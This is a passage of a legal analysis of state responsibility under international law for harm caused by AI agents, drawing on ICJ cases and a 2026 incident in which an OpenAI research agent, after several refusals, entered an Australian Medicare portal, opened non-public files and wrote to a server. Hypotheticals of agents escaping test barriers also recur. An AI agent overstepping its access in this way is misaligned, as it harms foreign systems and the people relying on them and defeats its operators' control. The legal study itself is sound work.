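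Suppose an escaped AI agent disables a Kenyan hospital. A patient dies when a ventilator stops, and a year later the hospital's caterer goes bankrupt because the hospital cut its food budget to pay for new computers. The attack is a factual cause of both losses. A court would probably compensate for the death but treat the bankruptcy as too remote, as the Trail Smelter tribunal did with shopkeepers' lost trade.

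The parties disputed this distinction in the International Court of Justice's 2022 *Armed Activities* judgment, which decided what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) for its invasion and occupation between 1998 and 2003. The DRC wanted Uganda to pay for all damage that would not have occurred without its wrongful acts, even if other causes had intervened. The Court kept the stricter test, but added that the required causal link may vary with the rule broken and the nature and extent of the injury.

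That flexibility could help a state harmed by AI, because the no-harm rule often requires governments to guard against what other people do. Nuno Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argues that an attacker's use of a well-known weakness in an AI system should not break the chain of causation, and that only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented attack might. He is writing about systems that governments deploy, so his argument applies to private developers only by analogy.

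### What proper regulation would have prevented

Causation is harder to prove when the breach is a failure to act, because the affected state has to show what would have happened if the government had acted as required.

Causation is easy to show for some omissions. If Albania had warned the British squadron about the mines, the ships would almost certainly have stayed out of the channel. A failure to regulate involves more steps. Suppose American officials should have made a developer test the barriers around its agents. Suppose also that there was a 90% chance the company would have obeyed, a 70% chance the test would then have found the flaw, and a 70% chance the repair would have worked. The chance of all three is 44%, so on these invented figures the agent would probably have escaped anyway.

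In the 2007 Genocide case, the ICJ found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. But it rejected Bosnia's claim for compensation and granted only a declaration, because it could not conclude with sufficient certainty that Serbia would have averted the genocide by complying. The Court also said that a state cannot excuse its inaction by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. One careless government among many can therefore be in breach and still owe no compensation.

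In 2022, Uganda relied on the Genocide judgment before the International Court of Justice, which had already found that Uganda failed to restrain rebel groups while occupying the Congolese district of Ituri. Uganda argued that the DRC had to prove that proper vigilance would have prevented the damage the rebels caused. The Court rejected the comparison because the Genocide case had not involved an occupation. For Ituri, it reversed the burden of proof, so Uganda had to pay for an injury unless it could show that its failure had not caused it.

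Kenya would want the same reversal of the burden of proof against the United States. It could argue that American authorities control California at least as firmly as Uganda controlled Ituri. The United States has the stronger argument, because the Court linked the reversal to occupation and had held in Corfu Channel that control of territory does not in itself shift the burden. The Court also wrote in its 2025 climate opinion that causation "cannot be presumed".

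Kenya has better support for the more modest request that the United States produce test records its officials hold or could obtain from the developer. In *Certain Activities* (2018), which decided what Nicaragua owed Costa Rica for digging channels through a wetland, the International Court of Justice said it may apply the burden of proof flexibly when the respondent is better placed to establish the facts. A judge could apply that reasoning to the test records.

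The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in its 2025 climate opinion. Auz, in *The Legal Consequences of Climate Harm*, explains that the court recommended scientific presumptions where direct causation is hard to establish and suggested reversing the burden of proof for structurally disadvantaged groups. The court was addressing victims' access to justice under human rights law, and the United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. The opinion is therefore weak support for a claim by Kenya, though it shows that judges can relax the proof of causation when they think victims would otherwise have no remedy.

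### When nobody can measure the loss

Courts are less strict about proof of the size of a loss once they are satisfied that the breach caused some damage. In the wetland case, Nicaragua had removed nearly 300 trees and cleared 6.19 hectares. Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million and valued the environmental damage at $2.9 million, based on losses over 50 years. Nicaragua said it owed no more than $188,504.

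The Court accepted that the digging had directly harmed timber, other raw materials, air quality and biodiversity. It found no proof that the wetland had lost its ability to protect against natural hazards, and it refused to pay for replacement soil because the channels had filled up again. It rejected both sides' main valuations and awarded $120,000 for the damage to the ecosystem as a whole. It justified this approach by citing the Trail Smelter tribunal, which had accepted that a sum could be "only approximate" if the evidence supported a reasonable inference.

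The Court was much stricter about Costa Rica's expenses. Costa Rica claimed $37,585.60 for surveillance flights in late 2010 and received $5,843.20, partly because some flights had carried journalists or gone elsewhere, and one flight claimed at 11.6 hours was logged at 4.6. It recovered the full $15,804 cost of a United Nations satellite report on the damage, but nothing for two satellite images, because the invoices did not list the area the images covered. According to ESCR-Net, a human rights network, the whole award came to $378,890.59 with interest, and Nicaragua paid it within five weeks.

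A government cleaning up after an AI intrusion should therefore keep careful records. Under the 2018 judgment, Kenya could not normally recover the regular salaries of officials who repaired its hospital servers. It could recover the cost of overtime and extra staff if it proved that the intrusion had made them necessary. It should also be able to recover the cost of a forensic report on the damage.

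The DRC's wartime losses were much larger and harder to document, and about twenty years had passed. The ICJ held that it may exceptionally award a "global sum", an overall amount within the range the evidence suggests, if a wrongful act has clearly caused an injury but nobody can calculate its exact size. It awarded $325 million in total, according to the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment*. Foster's *Room to Sue?* puts this at about 2.5% of what the DRC had sought.

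A global sum would suit a country where criminals had used one model to commit thousands of small frauds. The country could prove a sample of the frauds and estimate the rest, though on this record it should expect a cautious figure. The approach helps only with the amount, so it would not help a state that could not show that the host government's breach caused any of the frauds.

### Cumulative emissions

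In its climate opinion, the Court left causation to be assessed case by case. The United Nations text of the opinion describes the causal link as "more tenuous" than for local pollution but not impossible to prove. The Court rejected both the argument by some participants that causation could not be established because emissions come from so many sources and the argument by others that it should be presumed.

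The Court divided the problem into two parts. A claimant must show that human-caused climate change is responsible for an event or trend, such as more frequent floods, and science can often establish this. The claimant must also show how far a particular state or group of states is responsible for the damage. The Court thought the usual test was flexible enough for both. It added that each injured state may separately invoke the responsibility of every state whose wrongful act has damaged the climate.

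Scientists can calculate each state's total contribution to global emissions, but this figure does not by itself determine what the state owes. The wrongful act is the failure to take proper care, not the emission. If a state produces 4% of the world's emissions and a careful government would have reduced that to 3%, only one percentage point results from the breach. Foster likewise notes that not all of a state's emissions will be unlawful.

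Foster concludes that compensation may be possible if a claimant can prove a core causal connection, even when the extent of the damage is unclear. But she considers causation the main difficulty and says that a conservative reader might expect only a declaration, an inexact global sum, or both.

### How far the climate analogy works for AI

Some AI claims would be easier than climate claims. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had one probable source and one main victim, so the main dispute would be whether better supervision would have stopped the agents.

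The climate analogy is most useful when harm from several sources adds up. Suppose a Kenyan payment system fails whenever it receives more than 65,000 requests a second. One night, runaway AI agents from three countries send it 50,000, 40,000 and 30,000 requests a second. Any two of these groups would have crashed the system without the third, so no single group is a but-for cause, although together they clearly caused the crash. The ICJ has said that concurrent causes do not in themselves excuse a state from paying compensation, and a judge could divide the loss according to each group's share of the traffic, much as one might divide climate damage according to emissions.

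The analogy fits shared research less well. An American company might build a harmful model with a method published in Canada and parameters released in China. Tran argues that such long chains of contributors undermine the assumption, common in liability law, that a court can trace harm back along a single line. Nobody can measure the Canadian and Chinese contributions in tonnes. But a court would need to consider only the states that had breached a duty, not everyone who advanced the science, and publishing a useful method would rarely involve a breach.

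The hardest cases involve AI systems that react to one another. Two trading agents from different countries might each behave sensibly in tests but together crash a stock exchange. Marques warns that investigators may be unable to reconstruct such interactions. A company may delete its logs after a month, whereas scientists can estimate a country's emissions from decades ago.

Requiring developers to keep logs is an easy precaution, and a government that never did so should not benefit from the missing evidence. The DRC made a similar argument in 2022, saying that Uganda's occupation had led to the loss of evidence in Ituri. The Court did not adopt that reasoning when it reversed the burden of proof, so an affected state could not count on the argument succeeding.

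### Several responsible states

Article 47 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) covers several states that are responsible for the same wrongful act. The injured state may invoke the responsibility of each of them, but it may not recover more than its total loss. A state that pays may have a claim against the others. If the United States and Britain jointly ran a testing centre and jointly failed to secure it, Kenya could try to recover its full loss from either country.

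Three governments that each fail to supervise their own developers commit three separate wrongful acts, so Article 47 does not directly apply. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of several states that pollute a river through separate discharges. Each state is responsible for its own conduct under its own obligations.

When several actors are separately responsible for the same harm, one of them may sometimes have to pay for the entire loss. The International Court of Justice said this in 2022, citing Corfu Channel, in which Albania was responsible for the damage to British ships even though someone else had laid the mines. In other situations, the Court said, a court should divide responsibility among the contributors. It did not give a general test for choosing between the two.

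The 2025 climate opinion quotes this passage but omits the words about one contributor paying in full. Someone who read only the opinion might conclude that courts must always divide the loss, so an affected state should cite the 2022 judgment directly.

### Three host states and one loss

The choice between these approaches can make a large financial difference. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 agents built on the same model are being tested on one night, 500 in State X, 300 in State Y and 200 in State Z. One agent escapes and causes $100 million of damage in Kenya. The surviving records do not show which one it was, and each is equally likely. All three governments failed to require proper checks, which would have prevented 80% of such escapes.

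The chance that the agent came from X is 50%, so the chance that X's carelessness caused the loss is 80% of that, or 40%. The table applies three approaches and assumes that a court needs a probability above 50% to find causation.

| Host state | Chance that its carelessness caused the loss | But-for causation | Contribution to risk | Joint responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | Nothing | $40 million | Up to $100 million |
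| Y | 24% | Nothing | $24 million | Up to $100 million |
| Z | 16% | Nothing | $16 million | Up to $100 million |
| Kenya's total | 80% | Nothing | $80 million | $100 million |

Under but-for causation, Kenya's claim against each state fails, even though there is an 80% chance that one of them caused its loss. If each state pays for its contribution to the risk, Kenya recovers $80 million and bears the other $20 million, because careful governments would not have prevented every escape. Joint responsibility treats the three failures as one wrongful act, and there is an 80% chance that this act caused the loss, so Kenya can recover the full $100 million from any of the three states. If X pays, it might recover $30 million from Y and $20 million from Z, in proportion to the number of agents each hosted.

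As the law stands, Kenya would probably receive no compensation. The but-for approach is closest to the Genocide judgment, and joint responsibility is hard to justify unless the three governments acted together. Payment according to risk seems fairest, but no ICJ judgment has awarded compensation merely because a state made a loss more likely.

The Court has also been wary of simple percentages. In 2022 the DRC asked Uganda to pay 45% of all the damage from the conflict, supposedly the share of Congolese territory under Ugandan influence. The judges found no basis for this figure in law or fact. Kenya's percentages would be easier to defend because every agent was a possible cause of the loss, whereas influence over territory is weak evidence of who damaged what.

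Kenya could sue X alone, because under the climate opinion a state can invoke one state's responsibility without invoking everyone else's. Foster points out that the respondent might still object that the Court would have to rule on the obligations of states not before it.

### Remedies that do not depend on damage

Kenya could still obtain a declaration that X had breached its duty, if it had standing and a court had jurisdiction. A declaration can be valuable in later negotiations, even though it would not award Kenya the $100 million. The DRC's award also rested on a ruling against Uganda from December 2005, about sixteen years before the Court fixed the amount.

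An order to end a continuing breach might matter more, because it would affect the next test as well as the last one. According to the climate opinion, ending a breach may require a state to revoke the laws or administrative measures that constitute it. If X had exempted companies' internal tests from its safety rules, it might have to repeal the exemption. If circumstances required it, X might also have to guarantee that it would not repeat the breach, for example by promising to inspect the barriers before each high-risk test.

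A state must also continue to perform the duty it has breached. The Court gives the example of a government with an inadequate climate plan, which a competent court could order it to replace with a proper one. A judge could similarly order X to set up the supervision it had neglected. But the climate duty comes from a treaty with agreed goals, and no treaty specifies what adequate supervision of frontier AI involves, so an order about AI would probably have to leave X more choice in how it complies.

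### The 2006 principles on allocation of loss

The UN General Assembly's *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) offer a way to compensate victims without requiring proof that any government was careless. Under the principles, each state should make the operator of a hazardous activity liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance or another financial guarantee. In appropriate cases, companies should also pay into an industry-wide fund. If these sources do not cover the loss, the state of origin should make sure more money is available.

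Kenyan victims would still have to show that the activity had caused their loss, but they would not have to show what better regulation would have achieved. They could not recover anything from an individual developer without showing whose agent had escaped. A fund to which all three countries' developers contributed could pay them without that proof. The principles recommend national funds, but also encourage states to agree on international arrangements for particular hazards.

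The principles define the operator as whoever is "in command or control of the activity" when the incident occurs. That clearly covers a company whose agent escapes from a test. It may not cover the developer of an open-weight model that a stranger has altered, because the stranger then controls the activity. States could still make the developer liable, since the principles also allow liability for another person "where appropriate".

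Foreign victims should also have access to remedies as prompt, adequate and effective as those available to local victims of the same incident. A Kenyan hospital could then sue in California on the same terms as a hospital in Los Angeles. Host states should guarantee victims access to the information they need for their claims, which would help with the missing logs.

The principles do not bind the United States or China, because they are not a treaty and are mostly worded as what states "should" do. Tran sees insurance as a practical way to pay victims without deciding who in a long supply chain was at fault, and reports that major insurers are already testing policies for losses caused by chatbot errors. In a catastrophe, private cover might run out and the state might have to act as insurer of last resort, as some governments do for nuclear accidents. Taxpayers could reasonably object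 to underwriting a private company's risks, but one reason for the host state to do so is that people abroad who never agreed to those risks would otherwise bear the loss.

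## The Nuclear Tests cases and suing over a risk

A country that fears a training run would rather stop it than be compensated after the damage. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific. France denied that the fallout endangered anyone. These cases are the closest precedents for suing over a dangerous technology, but the Court never ruled on whether the tests were lawful.

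### Fallout from Mururoa

Between 1966 and 1972 France tested nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, mainly at Mururoa atoll, about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia complained that radioactive matter had fallen on its territory. France called the amounts negligible and cited reports by Australia's own radiation advisers, who had found no danger to public health.

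Australia claimed three rights:

1. Every state had a right to be free from atmospheric tests by anyone, under a custom that Australia believed had developed after the test ban treaty of 1963.
2. Australia's sovereignty entitled it to keep fallout off its territory, whether or not the fallout did damage. Australia, not France, should decide whether Australians were exposed to radiation.
3. France was violating the freedom of the high seas by polluting them and by interfering with ships and aircraft around the test site.

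France told the Court that it was "manifestly not competent" to hear the case, and stayed away from every hearing.

### The order of June 1973

Both countries asked for interim measures, which are temporary orders that protect a party's rights until the judgment. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973) explains that the judges can order these measures without being certain that they have jurisdiction, but they need a basis for it that looks adequate at first sight.

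The judges then set a low bar for the danger, observing that the scientific evidence, including United Nations reports, did "not exclude the possibility" that Australia might later prove irreparable damage from fallout. By eight votes to six, they told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. They did not protect the other two rights Australia had claimed, and they stressed that the order prejudged nothing. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France) (Interim Protection)* (1973) records the same vote in New Zealand's case.

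France carried out two more series of atmospheric tests, in mid-1973 and mid-1974. Australia called this "a clear and deliberate breach" of the order. The Court did not settle whether its interim measures are legally binding until 2001, when it held that they are in a case Germany brought against the United States.

### The promise that ended the case

In 1974 French officials began announcing that the tests would move underground. On 25 July the French president told a press conference that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last, and on 11 October the defence minister said there would be none in 1975.

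On 20 December the International Court of Justice (1974) held that these statements bound France. A state can legally bind itself by a public declaration, spoken or written, if it intends to do so. The promise is binding even if no other state accepts it or gives anything in return. France now had a legal duty to end the atmospheric tests, as Australia had wanted, so the judges decided by nine votes to six that Australia's claim no longer had any object. New Zealand's case, *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*, ended in the same way and by the same vote.

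Australia had not asked for this outcome. Its attorney-general had said that one of the French statements fell "far short of a commitment". France had never accepted that the law required it to stop the tests. The Court said that it had to interpret the statements itself, and that a state can bind itself while denying that it had any earlier duty.

Four of the dissenters, Judges Onyeama, Dillard, Jiménez de Aréchaga and Waldock, wrote jointly that Australia had a right to have its case decided. They could not see how the Court could declare France's obligations without first finding that it had jurisdiction over France. Judge de Castro doubted that France meant to give up atmospheric tests even if it later needed them again for its defence. Sir Garfield Barwick, whom Australia had appointed to sit in the case, objected that the majority had decided a point on which it had heard no argument.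 His objection is hard to answer, because the president's press conference and the defence minister's statement both came after the hearings closed.

### New Zealand's attempt to reopen its case

Each judgment allowed the applicant to ask the Court to examine the situation again if events affected the "basis" of the judgment. In June 1995 France announced a final series of eight tests, this time underground. New Zealand went back to the Court in August and asked it to declare the tests unlawful, or at least unlawful until France had assessed their environmental impact. Australia and four Pacific island states asked to join.

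The judges dismissed the request by twelve votes to three, as the United Nations' *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995) records. They reasoned that the 1974 judgment rested on a promise about atmospheric tests, so only another atmospheric test could affect its basis. Judge Weeramantry dissented, arguing that New Zealand was complaining of the same radioactive contamination, from the same country's explosions in the same ocean. He thought the Court would never have treated a move to underground testing as the end of the dispute in 1974 if it had known what scientists knew by 1995. Judge Koroma and Sir Geoffrey Palmer also dissented. New Zealand's prime minister, Jim Bolger, said the Court had decided on "purely technical grounds", Kelly reported for Reuters.

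### What the Court left open

After three rounds, the Court had not decided whether the tests were unlawful, whether France had consented to its jurisdiction, whether fallout is a legal wrong if it does no damage, or whether France had to assess the underground tests in advance. The cases are therefore precedents for interim protection and for binding promises. Australia argued that international law forbids a state to expose others to danger, but the Court never accepted or rejected that argument, so whether creating a risk is itself a breach of the no-harm rule depends on other authorities.

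De Castro came closest to discussing the substance. He thought that if a neighbour can demand an end to noxious fumes, as in Trail Smelter, Australia could ask the Court to end the fallout. But he was explaining why the Court should hear that claim, and he left the question of whether Australia would have to prove damage for a later stage.

An AI claim would also rest on weaker facts. The French government exploded the bombs itself, whereas private companies do most AI training and the host state is responsible only for supervising them poorly. The fallout could also be measured, and French and Australian scientists who met in May 1973 agreed on how much had fallen, though not on how dangerous it was. Most training runs leave nothing to measure abroad, and experts disagree about how large the risk is.

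The comparison works better once an agent has broken into a foreign network, because the intrusion may leave records. The victim state could then adapt Australia's second argument and say that an entry without its consent violated its sovereignty even if it caused no damage.

### Whether a host state has consented

The ICJ can decide a dispute only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction. A state can consent for a single case, through a treaty, or by a declaration under the "optional clause" of the Court's Statute. Such a declaration accepts jurisdiction in advance over disputes with other states that have made one. Iceland's declaration in February 2026 brought the number of participating states to 75, according to ASIL's *International Law in Brief* (2026).

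Few of the states that matter most for AI accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction under the optional clause. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* shows that the American and French declarations have ended, and China does not appear on the list. France withdrew its declaration in 1974 because of the Nuclear Tests litigation, and the United States withdrew its own in the 1980s during Nicaragua's case against it. Kenya's declaration has ended too, so Kenya could not use the clause to sue another state.

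Britain still accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, as its legal adviser Sally Langrish told the UN General Assembly in October 2025 (*The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court*). But its acceptance has conditions. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, examines Canada's declaration, which requires a claimant to give six months' notice before suing but lets Canada change its terms at once. Canada could therefore change them during the notice period to exclude the dispute. Penny considers Britain's 2017 declaration similar.

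States often narrow their consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice after being sued. Britain did so after the Marshall Islands sued it over nuclear disarmament, and Duncan (2017), in *International Court of Justice*, told Parliament of the changes. In October 2025, Germany responded to a case brought by Nicaragua by restricting its own declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction (Marquardt (2026), in *Necessitated Negotiations*).

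A claimant must also make its legal complaint clear before it sues. The Court dismissed the Marshall Islands' case in 2016 because it found that the country had not made Britain aware of a dispute. In 1974 Judge Gros made a related criticism of Australia, which for ten years had expressed "regrets" and "deep concern" about the tests without calling them unlawful. A government worried about a foreign AI project should therefore say in writing which obligation it thinks the host state is breaching.

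If the optional clause is unavailable, lawyers can look for a treaty that gives the ICJ jurisdiction. Australia relied on a 1928 agreement on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which France had left in force even though its newer declaration excluded defence matters. De Castro called this "a teasing mystery". France soon withdrew from that agreement as well. Most treaties that give the ICJ jurisdiction cover only disputes about the treaty itself, and no such treaty deals with frontier AI. The General Assembly could instead request a non-binding advisory opinion, which doesn't need the host state's consent.

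### Whether a state can sue on everyone's behalf

If an AI agent attacks a country's hospitals, that country can sue to protect its own rights, provided the ICJ has jurisdiction. It is less clear whether a country that has not been attacked could sue over a training run that endangers the whole world. In 1970 the ICJ said every state has a legal interest in obligations *erga omnes*, which are duties owed to all states. The four judges who dissented jointly in 1974 thought this made Australia's claim to a worldwide ban on atmospheric tests at least arguable. Judge de Castro disagreed because he thought Australia had no authority to speak for the international community.

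The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion supports the joint dissenters. In it, the court held that the duty to prevent significant harm from greenhouse gas emissions is an obligation *erga omnes*, meaning one owed to all states. A state that has suffered no injury can therefore demand that a breach stop, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

The Court based this on the interest that all states share in commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. A Kenyan hospital's network is not a commons, so Brazil would probably have no standing to sue over an attack on it. The argument is stronger for a danger that nobody could escape, such as an engineered pandemic or human extinction, though no court has applied it to AI. Standing also does not replace consent to a court's jurisdiction. In a 1995 case about East Timor, the ICJ held that it does not gain jurisdiction just because a duty is *erga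 omnes* (owed to all states).

### Proving urgency

The Court now grants interim measures only if there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm, a stricter test than the one it used in 1973. In 2006 it refused to halt construction of the pulp mills on the River Uruguay, partly because they would not start operating for at least another year.

Australia had good evidence of urgency. France had tested in six of the previous seven years, there were reports of a new series, and a week before Australia sued, a French minister had told parliament that the programme would go ahead. A claimant in an AI case would need similar evidence, such as a planned start date, proof that an earlier model had escaped, and signs that nobody had repaired the barriers it got through.

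The claimant would also have to show that money could not compensate for the harm. Deaths in a hospital clearly meet that condition, but a port's lost revenue probably does not. Extinction would be irreparable, but the claimant would struggle to prove that a particular training run made it imminent.

The Court may also act too slowly. It took 44 days to issue its order in 1973. At that pace, if a state sued on the first day of a 60-day training run, only 16 days of the run would remain when the order came. The state would do best to sue before the run began and ask for a limited order. In 1973 the Court told France only to keep fallout off Australia, without telling it to give up nuclear weapons. A judge might similarly order a government to keep AI agents off live networks until someone had tested the barriers.

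### Military secrets

France refused to tell Australia when it would test or how large the explosions would be, but anyone with the right instruments could measure the fallout. France also argued that the dispute fell within the exception in its declaration for "activities connected with national defence". The Court still made the interim order, since Australia could rely on the 1928 treaty, which France had accepted without that exception.

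Secrecy would be a much greater obstacle to a claim about a military AI model. A defence ministry could conceal the model's abilities, its test results and the project's existence, and no fallout would reveal them. Judges might not hold this secrecy against the state. In Corfu Channel, Britain withheld naval orders as secret, and the Court drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal. The claimant would probably have to wait for an intrusion and rely on the traces it left. A host state would find it harder to claim military secrecy for a model sold to the public.

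### When a promise about AI would bind a government

If a government had made a binding promise, an affected state could avoid most of the arguments about whether the no-harm rule covers AI. It would have to show only what the government had promised and that the government had broken that promise.

To bind a state, a promise must first come from someone with authority to speak for it. The Court had no doubt that the French president's public statements were acts of the French state. A company's chief executive has no such authority, so a promise by OpenAI does not bind the United States, even if the president praises it, unless the government adopts the promise as its own.

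The wording must also show that the state intends to accept a legal duty, and the Court reads statements narrowly when they would limit a state's freedom. The table applies these conditions to four invented statements.

| Statement | Would it bind the United States? |
|---|---|
| A minister says: "We expect developers to test their models carefully." | No. It expresses a hope about companies and promises nothing. |
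| The president signs a safety text that describes itself as voluntary. | No. The text disclaims any legal duty. |
| The president tells the UN: "From 1 January 2028, the United States will not allow AI agents to train on live networks until a federal institute has approved the barriers around them." | Probably. It is public, specific and addressed to other states. |
| A developer's chief executive makes the same promise for the company. | No. The speaker cannot commit the state. |

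Existing commitments fall short. The White House Accord is voluntary. The Paris Declaration promises a common evaluation framework, but too vaguely for a court to enforce easily. President Biden's 2023 executive order instructed American officials and promised nothing to other countries, so President Trump could revoke it without breaking a commitment to them.

A judge might also require clearer evidence of an intention to be bound than the Court did in 1974. In a 1986 border case between Burkina Faso and Mali, the ICJ refused to treat a remark by Mali's head of state to a news agency as binding, because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement. France, by contrast, could not have negotiated an end to its tests without undermining its claim that they were lawful. The United States, like Mali, could make an agreement if it wanted to bind itself on AI.

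A government cannot simply change its mind about a binding promise. The Court held that France had not reserved an arbitrary power to reconsider. But a promise covers only what its wording covers. New Zealand failed to reopen the case in 1995 because France had promised to stop atmospheric tests, and the new tests were underground. Similarly, if a government promised to inspect every training run above 10²⁶ operations, the promise would not cover an equally dangerous model trained with less computing power.

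## Testing the rule on the 2026 intrusion into an Australian government system

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, an American company, entered an Australian government system without permission. The incident is a useful test case for the no-harm rule because it crossed a border and Australia has published a good deal about it.

### What happened

On 18 June, OpenAI researchers had an internal model search the internet for figures on public spending on medicines. After several refusals, the agent got into the Medicare statistics portal, which holds data about Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files and wrote files to a server, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, gives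 the date as 19 June because it uses Australian time. It also says the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). In its email to the government, the company also said it had found no sign that the agent had obtained credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that officials did not believe the agent had reached personal information and had no evidence of a wider compromise of the agency's network. The government has since closed the portal and moved its data. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and was now public (National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns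 with OpenAI over Australian health data access*).

OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion on 11 August, while reviewing its agents' past activity. In *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, Stone (2026) counts 54 days from the intrusion to its discovery and another 30 before the company told Australia on 10 September. The company emailed a public inbox for security tips, although it had staff and lobbyists in the country. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident only after nine days.

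Accounts differ on how far the agent's activity went. Marles first called its contacts with three other government sites "entirely normal", but the timeline describes a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of them, a national health institute. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the premier of New South Wales also said an OpenAI agent had accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics office.

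It is also unclear whether anyone broke Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. However, it also says the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not show that the intrusion was lawful.

On 10 November, Albanese accepted the 18 recommendations from a government review. The government did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so the public record consists mainly of ministers' statements, the tabled documents and OpenAI's own account.

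### State of origin and significant harm

The verdicts that follow assume that the rule covers harm to computer systems, which remains uncertain.

The United States is very likely the state of origin, because OpenAI is an American company and its own research team ran the agent. A data centre abroad could at most add a second state of origin. Australia would not have to prove that Washington ordered the intrusion, and the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* notes that nobody has suggested it did.

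On the present evidence, we can be fairly confident that the harm was not significant. Albanese called the incident "minor" as far as personal privacy was concerned. By comparison, hackers took personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million people from the insurer Medibank in 2022 (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). The Medicare intrusion did place some burden on Australia, since officials had to investigate it with help from the country's signals intelligence agency. When Stone asked how much staff time this had taken, nobody in government could tell him.

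Australia could instead argue that the agent violated its sovereignty. As van Benthem explains on EJIL: Talk!, the *Tallinn Manual* recognises two ways to violate sovereignty, by infringing a state's territorial integrity or by interfering with an inherently governmental function. Writing files to a government server arguably fits the first. The second is less promising because the agent does not seem to have stopped the portal from working, and the government chose to close it afterwards.

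Even if Australia established a violation of its sovereignty, it might still have to show serious harm. A protest to Washington would have helped Australia's case under Kreuzer's test, but Albanese protested to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

### What American officials knew in June

There is no public evidence that the US government had actual knowledge before 18 June that OpenAI's agents might break into foreign systems. It probably did not have constructive knowledge either, though confidence in that conclusion is low.

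OpenAI knew more. It says one of its teams saw an agent gain disallowed internet access in late May, but that nobody yet understood the wider implications. Stone cites a *New York Times* report that employees had warned, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. These warnings would count against the United States only if they had reached officials, or if officials should have found out about them.

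Australia could argue that US officials should have asked OpenAI how it supervised its unreleased models. They had a way to find out, because OpenAI says it has worked with the US AI Safety Institute on testing, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a licensing order six days before the intrusion, but the order concerned who could use Anthropic's models, so it is weak evidence that officials expected an agent to break into a website during ordinary research.

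The timing of the other evidence favours the United States. Hugging Face disclosed its attack in July, Anthropic disclosed its own incidents the same month, and the German case became public in September. The US government was restricting the release of advanced models over cybersecurity by 26 June (OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026)). Officials may have had that concern for some time, but Australia would need documents showing they had it before 18 June.

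The danger also differed slightly from the one experts had discussed most. OpenAI had given this agent a task that required the internet, so checking that a test environment was sealed would not have been enough to prevent the intrusion. A careful official would have had to ask whether an agent with legitimate access would stop when a website refused its request.

### The care the United States took

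The United States probably fell short of a stringent standard of care, but confidence in this conclusion is low. No federal law required OpenAI to show officials how it supervised internal agents, and the government had the money and expertise to ask for more. The White House Accord does not change this assessment, because the companies signed it three months after the intrusion.

Besides California's law, American state attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI about decisions such as how to test and supervise models, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). These measures count as care by the United States. A court that judged officials only by what they knew in June could reasonably find that the country had taken enough care.

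OpenAI failed to notice the intrusion for almost two months, then waited a month to report it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company's response had not been good enough, Infobae reports. But OpenAI's carelessness does not show that the US government was careless. Australia would still have to identify a precaution that American officials should have required.

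### Notification

We can be fairly confident that the United States did not have to warn Australia before the research began, because nobody planning an internet search about medicine spending would have expected it to cause significant harm in Australia.

A duty to warn after the intrusion is more plausible. Albanese said that Australia had received no notification before 10 September, which would rule out a warning from Washington. But the United States could have warned Australia only if it knew of the intrusion, and there is no public evidence that federal officials learned of it before Australia did.

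From late July, however, officials knew about the attack on Hugging Face. They could have made OpenAI search its records for foreign victims and report each one immediately, which might have brought the warning forward by up to 30 days. Australia's complaint about this period is stronger than its complaint about June, because the danger was public knowledge by then. If the incident was serious enough to trigger California's 15-day reporting deadline, that deadline would have expired on 26 August, but the report would have gone to Californian officials, not to the Australian government.

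Even so, the United States probably did not breach a duty to notify (medium confidence). The duty to warn is clearest in an emergency, but this intrusion was over and had apparently done little damage.

### Causation and remedy

OpenAI admits that its agent entered the portal, so Australia could easily prove that it did. Australia probably could not prove that better American regulation would have kept the agent out (medium confidence).

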